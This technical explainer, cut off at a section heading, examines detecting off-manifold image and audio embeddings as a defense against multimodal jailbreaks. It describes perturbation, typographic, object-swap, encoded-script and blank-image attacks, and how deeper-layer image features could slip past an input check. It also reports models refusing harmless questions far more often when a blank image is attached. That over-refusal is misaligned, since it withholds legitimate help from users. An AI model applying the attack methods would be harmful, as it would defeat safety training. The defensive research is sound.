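# Detecting off-manifold input embeddings as a jailbreak defense for models with added image or audio inputs

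## How images enter a language model and how they are used to jailbreak it

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Developers often build one by training a small network to connect a pretrained language model and a pretrained image encoder. This network, called the connector (or projector or adapter), turns the encoder's outputs into vectors that the language model can process. Models that accept speech are often built the same way. Vision-language models built this way are known to be vulnerable to image jailbreaks, which are images that can get the model to fully answer a request it refuses as text. The image may contain part of the request or just accompany it.

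One proposed defense checks where the input vectors lie. The language model learned to refuse harmful requests from training on vectors that represent pieces of text, and the connector's vectors lie elsewhere. A program could therefore inspect the vectors before they enter the language model, and either raise an alarm when they lie too far from normal examples or move them closer. Vectors are *off-manifold* when they lie outside the region occupied by a chosen set of normal examples, called the *reference distribution*. Whether a vector is off-manifold depends on which reference distribution is used. For example, the vectors for a holiday photo are off-manifold relative to the vocabulary's vectors but ordinary relative to those of other holiday photos.

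### From pixels to visual tokens

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, an open model that is old but still common in jailbreak research. Its design is among the simplest of its kind. Its language model is Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tuned Llama 2 (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024). Its image encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions.

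Vicuna splits a text prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's row in a table. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each. Each row is a token's input embedding, the vector that the first layer receives.

The software first scales an image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into squares of 14 by 14, which gives 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. CLIP processes the patches together and returns a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. The connector then processes each vector separately, multiplying it by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. This produces a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as a row of the text table. The 576 resulting vectors, called visual tokens, are placed in the sequence alongside the embeddings of the user's words, and Vicuna's first layer processes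 them all in the same way.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the same path compactly. For an image $x$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$,

$$V = E(x), \qquad Z = P(V), \qquad p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the connector, $f$ the language model and $\mathrm{emb}$ the table lookup, and the square brackets join two sequences end to end. The defense concerns $Z$.

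Liu and colleagues' recipe has two stages. The first trains only the connector, using 558,000 image-text pairs to align visual features with the word embedding space. The second uses 665,000 instructions about images and updates the language model as well. This kind of training scores only the text of the answer, so no term rewards visual tokens for resembling word embeddings, and they show little resemblance. In one of Lee and colleagues' models, the average visual token is almost perpendicular to the average text token at the input.

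An attacker also has much more freedom with images than with text. Each text position must hold one of the 32,000 vectors in the table, so there are $32{,}000^{576}$ ways to fill 576 positions, a number with about 2,600 digits. An image has 338,688 color values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 800,000 digits. More importantly, a small change to a pixel makes a small change to the visual tokens, so an attacker can steer them. But the attacker can supply only vectors that the encoder and connector can produce. The 576 visual tokens contain about 2.4 million numbers, and only 338,688 pixel values determine them, so images can produce almost none of the conceivable values of $Z$.

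### Refusals learned from text

Developers teach a model to refuse after it has learned language. They fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and commonly follow with preference training, in which people or another model compare answers and each update makes the preferred kind more likely. When the requests are typed, both stages adjust the weights in response to text embeddings. In a LLaVA-style model, this training happens before the connector is added.

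Text is more convenient to train on, even for a developer who could start over with images. The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI observes in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that good fine-tuning data are relatively abundant and diverse in text. Tang, Xin and colleagues warn in *The Safety Reminder* (2025) that further safety tuning can make a finished vision-language model forget other skills.

Safety training carries over only partly to images. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful instructions in an invented script of colored shapes and gave the model two images, one with the message and one with a legend for decoding it. The attack succeeded on 40.9% of requests against Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for a typed version that used nonsense words in place of the shapes. This difference does not show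 that distance in embedding space caused the higher success rate with images.

### Four kinds of image jailbreak

In a *perturbation attack*, the attacker optimizes an image's pixel values against a model. The attacker picks an opening that a compliant answer would have, such as "Sure, here is how to", and computes how each pixel would have to change to make that opening more probable, working backward through the language model, the connector and the encoder. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats the process many times. Azulay and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single image made this way can get a model to follow many different harmful instructions. Tang and colleagues tested perturbations that could move each pixel value by at most 32, 64 or 128 on a scale of 0 to 255; at 128 the noise is easy to see. Computing the changes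 requires a model's weights, but attackers who lack the target's weights can optimize the image on a similar model and transfer the result, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*.

A *typographic attack* needs no optimization. The attacker writes the harmful request into the image as text and adds an innocent typed prompt. In FigStep, a benchmark of such images, a picture might show the heading of a list of steps for some crime, with the items left blank, while the typed prompt asks the model to fill in the list. Azulay and colleagues note that these attacks have become somewhat less effective against frontier models.

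Other attacks use pictures of something harmful. For example, a photo shows a weapon, and the typed question asks how to make the object in the photo. MM-SafetyBench, another benchmark, pairs harmful images with harmless typed questions. Azulay and colleagues edited the harmful object out. In one of their attacks, a banana replaces a bomb, the rest of the scene stays the same, and the prompt asks the model to act on whatever the scene implies. This attack is hard to catch with a defense that looks for strange images, because the edited picture is still a realistic scene and there is no obvious reason for its embeddings to be unusual among those of other photographs.

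In the last kind of attack, the image carries no part of the harmful request. The user types the request openly and attaches a blank white square or an irrelevant landscape, and some models that would refuse the text alone now answer it. The VLSafe benchmark, which Tang and colleagues also used, is similar in that it puts the harmful request in the text and pairs it with an image. If unfamiliar embeddings in the sequence do weaken refusals, attacks with blank or irrelevant images should show the effect most clearly, because these images contain no hidden message that could explain the result.

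### Where the defense would act

Both forms of the defense act after the connector produces $Z$ and before the language model's first layer processes it.

The flagging form computes a score $s(Z)$ for how far the visual tokens lie from a reference distribution. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system can refuse, discard the image and answer from the text, or send the request to a slower check. Otherwise, $Z$ passes through unchanged. The correcting form instead replaces $Z$ with some $Z'$ that lies closer to the text embeddings and passes that to the model. The aim is for refusals learned on text to work again while $Z'$ keeps enough of the image's content for the model to answer benign questions about it.

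A flagging rule that used the vocabulary table as its reference distribution would flag nearly every image, harmless or not, because the connector's outputs as a group lie away from the text embeddings. A usable rule probably has to take ordinary images as its reference, in which case it would detect unusual images rather than distance from text. A defense that corrects embeddings instead of flagging them can still use text as its target.

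A check at the connector output takes little compute because it processes only a few hundred vectors, and it finishes before the language model has computed anything. However, no published detector appears to have been tested there. The closest ones use either hidden states (the vectors that represent tokens at later layers) or embeddings from a separate encoder such as CLIP. Tang and colleagues' detector, for instance, applies logistic regression to the last layer's hidden state while the model is already generating its answer. Good results with that detector are encouraging for a check at the input, but they concern a different representation.

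### Three measures

Suppose a detector scores ten inputs, giving higher scores to those farther from the reference distribution. The five attacks score 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and the five benign inputs score 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

Pairing every attack with every benign input gives 25 pairs. The attack scores higher in 22 of them, so the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is 22/25, or 0.88. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

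AUROC describes the ranking, so it is 0.88 whatever the threshold, but a working system has to choose a threshold. If it flags every score of 5 or more, it catches four attacks but also stops the benign input that scored 6. Its false positive rate, the share of benign inputs that it flags, is one in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 7 lowers the false positive rate to zero but lets two attacks through.

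Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer, and it depends on the whole system. If the undefended model answers four of the five attacks and refuses the one that scored 8, its attack success rate is 80%. With the detector's threshold set at 5, only the attack that scored 3 reaches the model, which answers it, so the rate falls to 20%. If the model had refused that attack instead of the one that scored 8, the same detector would have reduced the rate to zero. Detection figures therefore do not convert directly into attack success rates.

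Attack success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Tang and colleagues used one judge model to assess whether an answer served the attacker's goal. Azulay and colleagues took a majority vote of three judges and counted only clear and actionable answers. They also counted a request as broken if any of five attempts succeeded, which can make a model look much weaker than a single attempt would.

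### Which current models the idea fits

The clearest current example of adding image input to a text-only model is an experiment by Lee and colleagues. They joined the image encoder of Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, through a connector with about 50 million. They trained only the connector, so the weights with which GLM-5.2 learned to refuse didn't change. To give their connectors a better starting point, they also fitted a linear map (with an offset) from one model's token embeddings to another's. Maps from Kimi to models of the Qwen3 family left 77% to 89% of the squared size of the target embeddings unexplained. A detector built for one language model therefore seems to need a new reference distribution before it can be reused on another.

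Many open releases keep the connector but train the parts together. Kimi K2.5 has an encoder, a connector and a language model, and the Kimi Team trained them jointly on about 15 trillion mixed tokens. An input check could still be added to such a model, but its rationale, that the language model has had little training on the connector's output vectors, applies much less. Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter successor that Kimi (2026) announced with "native vision capabilities", still has a connector, as a Hugging Face user's export of the weights shows (immanuelpeter, in *MoonViT V2*). That connector ends in a normalization step that rescales every visual token's vector to roughly the same length, so a detector could learn little from the length and would have to use the direction.

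The term "early fusion" has no consistent meaning, so it doesn't reliably indicate how images enter a model. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses it for designs like LLaVA's, in which image features join the text before the language model. The Kimi Team uses it to mean adding images early in training. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, advertises "early fusion training" for Qwen3.5, but according to *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026), that model has a single connector at the input.

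Models that feed image features into deeper layers pose a more serious difficulty, because a check at the input misses those features. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes one such design, called DeepStack. In addition to the ordinary connector at the input, three more connectors take features from intermediate layers of the encoder and add them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers. The robotics-oriented model in *Cosmos 3* (2026) also uses DeepStack.

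How much an input check would miss depends on the model. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recolored an object in a photo, either only in the input or only in the deeper entries, and asked the model its color. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, changing the input switched 65% to 74% of answers, while changing the deeper entries switched none. In the original DeepStack model, the deeper entries switched 63% and the input only 5%. In Qwen3-VL, however, the deeper entries gain influence when the input is poor. When the two carried conflicting stripe patterns, the deeper entries switched 20% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers with a clean input and 81% with a mildly blurred one. Nobody has shown that refusals behave the same way, but an attacker who knew about an input check would have a reason to try exploiting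 this. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of DeepStack that sped up training but did not improve results much, and the finished model does not use it.

Cross-attention also lets image information bypass the language model's input sequence, because the model's layers attend to a separate set of image vectors. T5Gemma 2 is a mixed case. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that its visual tokens enter an encoder along with the text, and that every block of the decoder, the half that writes the answer, then reads the encoder's output. A check at the encoder's input would work, but one at the decoder's input would miss the image. Gemma 3 puts 256 visual tokens directly into the decoder's prompt, so a check at the decoder's input would cover them.

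According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most sizes in Google's newer Gemma 4 family have image encoders that stayed frozen during pretraining. The 12-billion-parameter model has no image encoder and uses a single matrix multiplication to map raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the embedding space, so a detector there would be operating on something close to pixels. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that this model's early and middle layers do the encoder's job, with the output depending strongly on the image positions up to layer 22. Any information a detector needs about the meaning of an image is therefore probably not yet present in the input embeddings.

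Off-manifold detection is least suited to models that read images as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, added 131,072 image codes and 4,096 audio codes to their model's vocabulary, so every image becomes a sequence of rows from the embedding table and no single vector can fall outside that table. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that uses such codes only to generate images and reads images through continuous features, so an input check could still apply to it.

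Audio enters the model the same way images do. The two smallest Gemma 4 models pass sound in 40-millisecond chunks through a 305-million-parameter encoder, and the language model receives the resulting continuous vectors without rounding them to entries in a fixed list. A check on these audio embeddings would go in the same place as one for images and would use a reference distribution built from ordinary sound.

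## Where image embeddings lie relative to text embeddings

Visual tokens differ from text embeddings in length and direction. The two affect the language model in different ways, and a detector can measure each separately.

### Visual tokens are much longer

A vector's norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured norms at the connector output, where an input check would operate. They ran 1,000 samples from three image benchmarks through four open models and compared the average visual token with the average row of the vocabulary table.

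| Model | Visual token norm | Text embedding norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

Token lengths vary widely around these averages. In LLaVA-1.5 their standard deviation is 46, which is more than the mean, so a minority of tokens must be far longer than the rest. A detector that flagged long tokens would have to allow for very long ones in ordinary images.

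Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, found the same gap in nine models they built by training connectors between three language models and three image encoders, with everything else frozen. In all nine, visual token embeddings were longer than text token embeddings, often by one to two orders of magnitude. When they plotted the entries of the longest visual token in each model, the values followed a bell curve with no extreme outliers, so a defense could not close the gap by dropping a few coordinates. These entries were roughly 100 times smaller with OLMo than with Llama 3 or Qwen2.

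Much of the length comes from the image encoder. Li and colleagues found that the outputs of two common encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, had average norms of 29 and 72. Three of the four connectors in the table then shorten the vectors (Qwen2.5-VL's takes them from 3,484 to 57), while LLaVA-1.5's lengthens them. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024) reports that token norms grew during training.

### What a large norm does inside the model

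Most current language models use a design called pre-norm. Each block normalizes a copy of the vector, computes an update from the copy, and adds the update to the original:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)}))$$

Normalizing divides a vector by the typical size of its entries. If a vector of norm 40 and a vector of norm 1 point the same way, the block therefore receives practically the same input and computes practically the same update for both. Adding that update to the original vector can change the direction of the shorter one substantially, but barely changes the direction of the longer one.

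Li and colleagues put this into a formula. If the update has length $C$ and makes an angle $\phi$ with the vector $h$, the vector turns by an angle $\theta$ given by

$$\tan\theta = \frac{C \sin\phi}{\lVert h \rVert + C\cos\phi}$$

An update of length 1 at a right angle to a vector turns it by 45 degrees if the vector's norm is 1 and by 1.4 degrees if its norm is 40. The derivation assumes that all tokens in a layer receive updates of similar size and angle, which is only roughly true of real models.

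The prediction still mostly holds. In Krojer and colleagues' models, a text token's cosine similarity to its own input embedding (the cosine of the angle between the two, where 1 means the same direction) often fell below 0.4 by the fourth layer, while a visual token's often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers. Li and colleagues found the largest differences in turning rate between visual and text tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, the models with the largest gaps in norm. They also report an exception, Ovis 2.5, which builds its visual tokens from a learned visual vocabulary. Its visual vectors have a norm of 64, against 1.38 for text, yet the two kinds of token turn at about the same rate, so norm alone evidently does not determine how a token changes across layers.

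Shrinking visual tokens to the length (norm) of text tokens as a defense could make an already trained model worse at understanding images, even though it leaves the tokens' directions unchanged. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried something similar by multiplying the connector's outputs by 0.01. The early layers then transformed visual tokens much as they transform text, but the model understood images less well. Li and colleagues instead added a normalization layer after the connector and trained with it in place, which raised the average score of a LLaVA-style model built on Llama 3.2 from 59.0 to 62.0 across nine benchmarks. The results probably differ because a model trained on long visual tokens comes to depend on their length.

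### Looking up the nearest word

To study direction, researchers often ask which word a visual token is closest to. They compute the cosine similarity between the token $h$ and every row $e_i$ of the vocabulary table,

$$\cos(h, e_i) = \frac{h \cdot e_i}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert}$$

and read off the rows with the highest scores. The division removes length from the comparison. One distortion remains: if all the vectors share a common component, any two of them will look similar. *Align, Integrate, and Fire* (2026) warns of this and subtracts the mean of the text embeddings first.

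Fan and colleagues applied the plain version, which they call EmbedLens, to LLaVA-1.5 and several newer models. They found that visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 fall into three groups.

*Sink tokens* are nearly identical from image to image. Some of them begin as unusually long vectors inside CLIP. The centers of this group in 1,000 random images had cosine similarities above 0.99, and their nearest vocabulary entry is the fragment "igh". Other sink tokens receive heavy attention inside the language model but carry little content, and their nearest entry is "jav".

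*Dead tokens* make up around 30% of image tokens. They barely change between images, their nearest vocabulary entries are punctuation and broken syllables, and they receive little attention from the language model. Deleting them raised LLaVA-1.5's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

About 60% of image tokens are *alive tokens*, which carry information specific to the image. They lie closer to the text embeddings than the other image tokens do, and a single alive token can encode an object's identity, its color and a count at once.

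Even so, the lookup rarely returns the right word for a visual token. Fan and colleagues tested tokens from inside the labeled outlines of objects. The lookup returned the object's label for only about 2% of these tokens at the input and about 10% after the seventh layer.

Because of these groups, roughly 230 of the 576 visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 carry almost no information about the image. A detector that averages its score over all the tokens would dilute any signal from the others. However, a token that is the same in nearly every ordinary image could help detect attacks if they changed it. None of these studies tested jailbreak images, so it is unknown whether attacks do this. The idea would not transfer to the newer models Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL, because Fan and colleagues found no such repetitive clusters in them.

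### Text in context is a closer match

The vocabulary table holds an embedding for each word without any context. Krojer and colleagues suspected that these were the wrong embeddings to compare image patches with, so their method, LatentLens, uses the hidden states of words in context. They ran about three million short image descriptions from the Visual Genome dataset through each language model and saved the words' hidden states at eight layers. For a given visual token, they then retrieved the five saved states with the highest cosine similarity. For a patch of a clock tower, for example, these might include the state for "clocks" from a phrase about a stone tower with gold clocks.

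GPT-5 judged whether any of the five retrieved words related to the patch, and it agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, it found 68% of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with lookup in the input table, and 24% with lookup in the output table, which the model uses to turn its last hidden state into a next word.

An input check depends on the results at the input, which vary more with the choice of model. With the vocabulary table, 34% to 62% of visual tokens were interpretable from the input onward in the models built on OLMo, but under 20% were in those built on Qwen2. With LatentLens, 60% to 85% were interpretable at nearly every layer in nearly all of the nine purpose-built models. Among six models that others had released, the LatentLens average was 55% to 62% for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33% to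 35% for two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

Different criteria help explain why these percentages are so much higher than Fan and colleagues' 2%. Fan and colleagues required the exact label of the object, while Krojer and colleagues' judge also accepted loosely related concepts and words for things elsewhere in the picture, which together made up about a third of the accepted words. The comparison between the methods is also biased, since a collection of image descriptions is full of visual words and a vocabulary table is full of word fragments. But that bias cannot explain most of the result, because when Krojer and colleagues used LatentLens with the same collection on a connector after only 100 of its 12,000 training steps, just 12% of its tokens were interpretable.

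The text states closest to a visual token at the input came mostly from the middle of the model, around layers 8 to 16. This is surprising because one would expect a token at the input to resemble text at the first layers. Most of the closest states came from layer 8 with OLMo and SigLIP, and from layer 16 with Qwen2 and SigLIP. Krojer and colleagues saved states only at layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and the last two, so the location is approximate. All six released models showed a similar jump from the input to a later layer, though in Qwen2-VL-7B it went only to layer 4.

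Krojer and colleagues attribute this to the processing the encoder has already done. A word enters the language model with the same embedding whatever sentence it is in, and the model needs several layers to work out what it means in that sentence. CLIP processes all the image patches together before the language model starts, so a visual token already includes information about its context. Fan and colleagues provide separate evidence from versions of LLaVA-1.5 they trained so that visual tokens skipped the early layers. A version that inserted them at layer 5 scored 53.3 on average, slightly above the original's 52.7.

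Visual tokens seem to point toward relevant text while lying well outside the region that text occupies. For Llama 3 and Qwen2 with CLIP, the highest cosine similarity between a visual token and any saved text state at layer 16 clustered in two ranges, 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.35 to 0.4. Even a cosine of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the lower cluster may be background and the higher one the main content of the picture.

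### The same measurements on speech

In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to the connector outputs of three speech models, after subtracting the mean of the embedding table. For SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, the nearest entries were often English words that matched the meaning of the speech, even when the speaker used another language. The French word *mort* ("died") was near "die", and *mardi* ("Tuesday") was near "Sunday". For Phi-4-Multimodal, the nearest entries matched the sound instead, and those for *mari* ("husband") were "mixtures", "aris" and "ari". Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the speech encoders, since the first two models use Whisper, which OpenAI trained to translate as well as transcribe. At most about half of the spoken words were decipherable by any of their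 criteria, so the outputs of speech connectors also mostly don't match vocabulary entries.

There is less evidence on embedding length. According to *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026), *Understanding the Modality Gap* (Xiang et al., 2025) found that speech and text representations have similar directions but different magnitudes. The 2025 study attached a speech encoder to four language models through a two-layer connector. The summary describes representations in general, so it does not show how large the gap is at the connector output.

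Speech models show that the gap is partly a design choice. Developers can train a speech connector to match the embeddings of the words in a recording's transcript. *Align, Integrate, and Fire* aligns stretches of sound with transcript tokens and penalizes the connector when its outputs differ from those tokens' embeddings. *SpeechMapper* (2026) pretrains its connector with the language model's frozen embedding layer as the target. The same training is harder to set up for images because a photo has no transcript that assigns a word to each patch.

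*Is Text All You Need?* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech connector whose outputs cannot leave the text region, if that region is defined as the convex hull of the vocabulary table, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every row. The connector represents each moment of sound as a weighted average of 16 rows of the table, so its outputs always lie inside the hull. The resulting model transcribes clean speech with about 4% of words wrong and recognizes emotions with 84% accuracy. But the outputs are not text-like in any ordinary sense. The 16 rows get nearly equal weights, and the ones the connector picks most often are unrelated word fragments that occur in almost every recording. A detector that accepted everything inside the hull would accept all these outputs, so being inside the hull is a poor test of whether an input resembles text.

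### Whether text embeddings form a manifold

The word "off-manifold" suggests that text embeddings lie on a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat up close and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. The vocabulary table is only a finite set of points, so the question is whether they look like a sample from such a surface.

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) introduces a statistical test for whether token embeddings lie on a manifold. The test counts how many other tokens lie within a radius $r$ of a chosen token. On a $d$-dimensional surface, doubling the radius multiplies the count by $2^d$, or by four on a flat sheet. A plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius should therefore be a straight line with slope $d$. A significant change in slope at some radius is evidence against a manifold around that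 token.

They also tested a looser "fiber bundle" hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as the radius grows. For example, a strand of spaghetti is three-dimensional at scales smaller than its thickness but effectively one-dimensional at larger scales. Only an increase in slope is evidence against this hypothesis.

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 tokens of GPT-2, 33 of Llemma 7B, 40 of Mistral 7B and 54 of Pythia 6.9B. It rejected the looser version at a few tokens in each model except Pythia. The rejections cover only about one token in a thousand, but a manifold has to be regular everywhere, so a few solid exceptions rule it out for the table as a whole. Passing the test at the other tokens doesn't prove that the table is regular there. The estimated dimension also varies a lot from token to token. At small radii in Mistral, it is 9 or less for a quarter of tokens and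 220 or more for another quarter.

The test does not rule out every manifold, because it assumes that the surface does not bend too sharply. Robinson and colleagues set that limit by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. The token embeddings could still lie on a surface with very tight curves, but such a surface would be of little practical use because distances measured along it would be unstable.

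*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic and concludes that low-dimensional manifolds may approximate token embeddings. It takes each token's 1,200 nearest neighbors and counts the perpendicular directions needed to capture 95% of the variation among them. The count ranges from 508 to 635 for the GPT-2 tokens listed, compared with about 605 to 611 for random vectors. The lowest counts belong to coherent groups, such as numbers and years, so there is local structure. Still, 508 dimensions against a random baseline of about 605 is weak support for a low-dimensional surface.

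The defense can work even if the embeddings don't form a manifold. A detector that measures how far a vector is from known normal examples needs only those examples and a distance measure. Smoothness matters for methods that fit a surface to the text embeddings and move visual tokens onto it, so Robinson and colleagues' result is a reason for caution with those methods. For other methods, "off-manifold" can have the weaker meaning of lying where the reference distribution has few or no points.

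### Choosing the reference distribution

Based on the measured norms, nearly every image lies far from the vocabulary table. Two vectors are always at least as far apart as the difference in their lengths, so a LLaVA-1.5 visual token of average length is about 39 away from a typical row even if both point in the same direction. If they point in opposite directions, the distance is 41, so the small differences between images' scores would mostly reflect length. Raising the threshold until ordinary photos pass would mean calibrating on ordinary images. Ignoring length helps only a little, because the directions Lee, O'Neill and colleagues measured are nearly perpendicular.

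Image patches look more normal when compared with text in context, provided that the detector compares only directions and uses hidden states from the middle layers. Patches that show something describable would score as fairly normal. Patches that correspond to no words are most likely to stand out, which could include adversarial noise but would also include plain walls and the dead tokens of LLaVA-1.5. This reference would probably do worst on typographic attacks. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, patches of rendered text retrieved exactly the words written in the image, so a picture of a written harmful request would look more like text than a photo does. However, a system could pass the retrieved words to an ordinary text filter. The lookup takes about 29 milliseconds per image, and keeping only 1% of the saved collection reduced it to about 250 megabytes with little loss of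 interpretability.

If the detector uses ordinary images as its reference, the score depends heavily on which images the developer collected. A typographic attack on a white background would stand out among holiday photos but not among scanned documents. Blank squares would pass if the collection contained some. Perturbed images seem the most promising target for detection, since an optimizer pushes their visual tokens into regions where those of photographs may never fall. But the detector might also flag X-rays and circuit diagrams.

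Any reference a developer picks is specific to one connector. Krojer and colleagues retrained a connector with the same data and design but a different random seed, and on average only about half of each visual token's five nearest text neighbors stayed the same. A developer who retrains the connector should therefore expect to recalibrate the detector.

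## Whether distance from text explains the loss of refusals

The proposed defense assumes that visual tokens put a language model into states where refusals no longer trigger because these tokens lie far from the text embeddings on which the model learned to refuse. This distance is well documented, but it may not cause the loss of refusals. If it does, even an image without content should weaken refusals, models with a larger distance between visual and text embeddings should refuse less often, and reducing that distance should restore refusals.

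### Blank images

Blank images weaken refusals in LLaVA-1.5. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version harmful requests from VLSafe, which a model can answer without looking at the picture. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests with text alone, 61.5% with a photo, and 56.9% with a blank image instead, so the content of the photos mattered little.

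The size of the effect depends on the requests and the judge. *VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with different requests, a blank image raised the same model's attack success rate from 15% to 34%. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise of 28 percentage points.

Many other models behave differently. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to each of several models, with and without a blank white image, and measured how often the attack succeeded.

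| Model | Text only | With blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 13% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% | 7% |
| Pixtral-12B | 48% | 81% |

Only the changes for Claude, Flash-Lite and Pixtral are statistically significant, and two of those three models became safer. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Zhang and colleagues tested separately, became less safe by 39 points. The extra caution in the hosted models can also lead them to refuse harmless questions. Claude refused 12% of harmless questions on sensitive topics without an image and 63% with one.

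Distance does not seem to predict whether a model refuses more or less. The ratio of visual-token norm to text-embedding norm is even larger in Qwen2.5-VL than in LLaVA-1.5, yet the blank image had no clear effect on Qwen2.5-VL. A system message that mentioned a nonexistent attached file raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals of harmless questions from 14% to 40%, although 10 of those 26 percentage points came from having a system message at all. That test had no visual tokens, so their distance from text cannot explain the increase.

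A narrower causal claim is still consistent with these findings. Refusals might depend on whether a model has had safety training with images attached, in which case visual tokens could be far from text and still resemble inputs seen in that training. Zhang and colleagues did find that the behavior changes abruptly between generations of one model family. A blank image raised refusals of sensitive but harmless questions by 8 points in Qwen2-VL, 1 point in Qwen2.5-VL and 28 points in Qwen3-VL, and only the Qwen3-VL increase is significant. They could not see what had changed in training, so this explanation remains a guess.

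### Whether a larger gap goes with more unsafe answers

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, compared models with gaps of different sizes. Their measure, the Modality Integration Rate (MIR), adds up the difference between visual and text vectors over all $K$ layers:

$$\mathrm{MIR} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{FID}\big(\omega(\alpha_k f_k^v),\ \omega(\alpha_k f_k^t)\big)$$

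Here $f_k^v$ and $f_k^t$ are the visual and text vectors at layer $k$, $\alpha_k$ rescales both so that the text vectors have an average length of 1, and $\omega$ removes outliers. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, summarizes each set of vectors by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_v - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_v + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_v \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\big)$$

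MIR grows when the two sets of vectors have different centers or shapes. Because it covers every layer, it is a weak measure of the connector output in particular.

Yang and colleagues measured unsafe rates on 750 harmful requests from the HADES benchmark, each with a matching photo from Google. Models with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers. The correlation between gap and unsafe rate was 0.71 when the gap was measured after fine-tuning and 0.78 when it was measured after pretraining, which trains only the connector.

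The number of models behind these correlations is unclear. The paper mentions five and names four, while its appendix lists six checkpoints, including Yang and colleagues' own. A correlation of 0.71 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.18 with five models and about 0.11 with six, so chance could easily have produced it. Some of the listed checkpoints are also related, since two are versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same pretraining and two more are versions of the 13-billion-parameter model. Larger models might both integrate images better and refuse more reliably, which would produce a correlation even if the gap had no effect on refusals.

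The evidence that the gap persists through fine-tuning is better. Across five data points, a model's MIR before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.93 with its MIR afterward (p ≈ 0.02).

### Shrinking the gap during training

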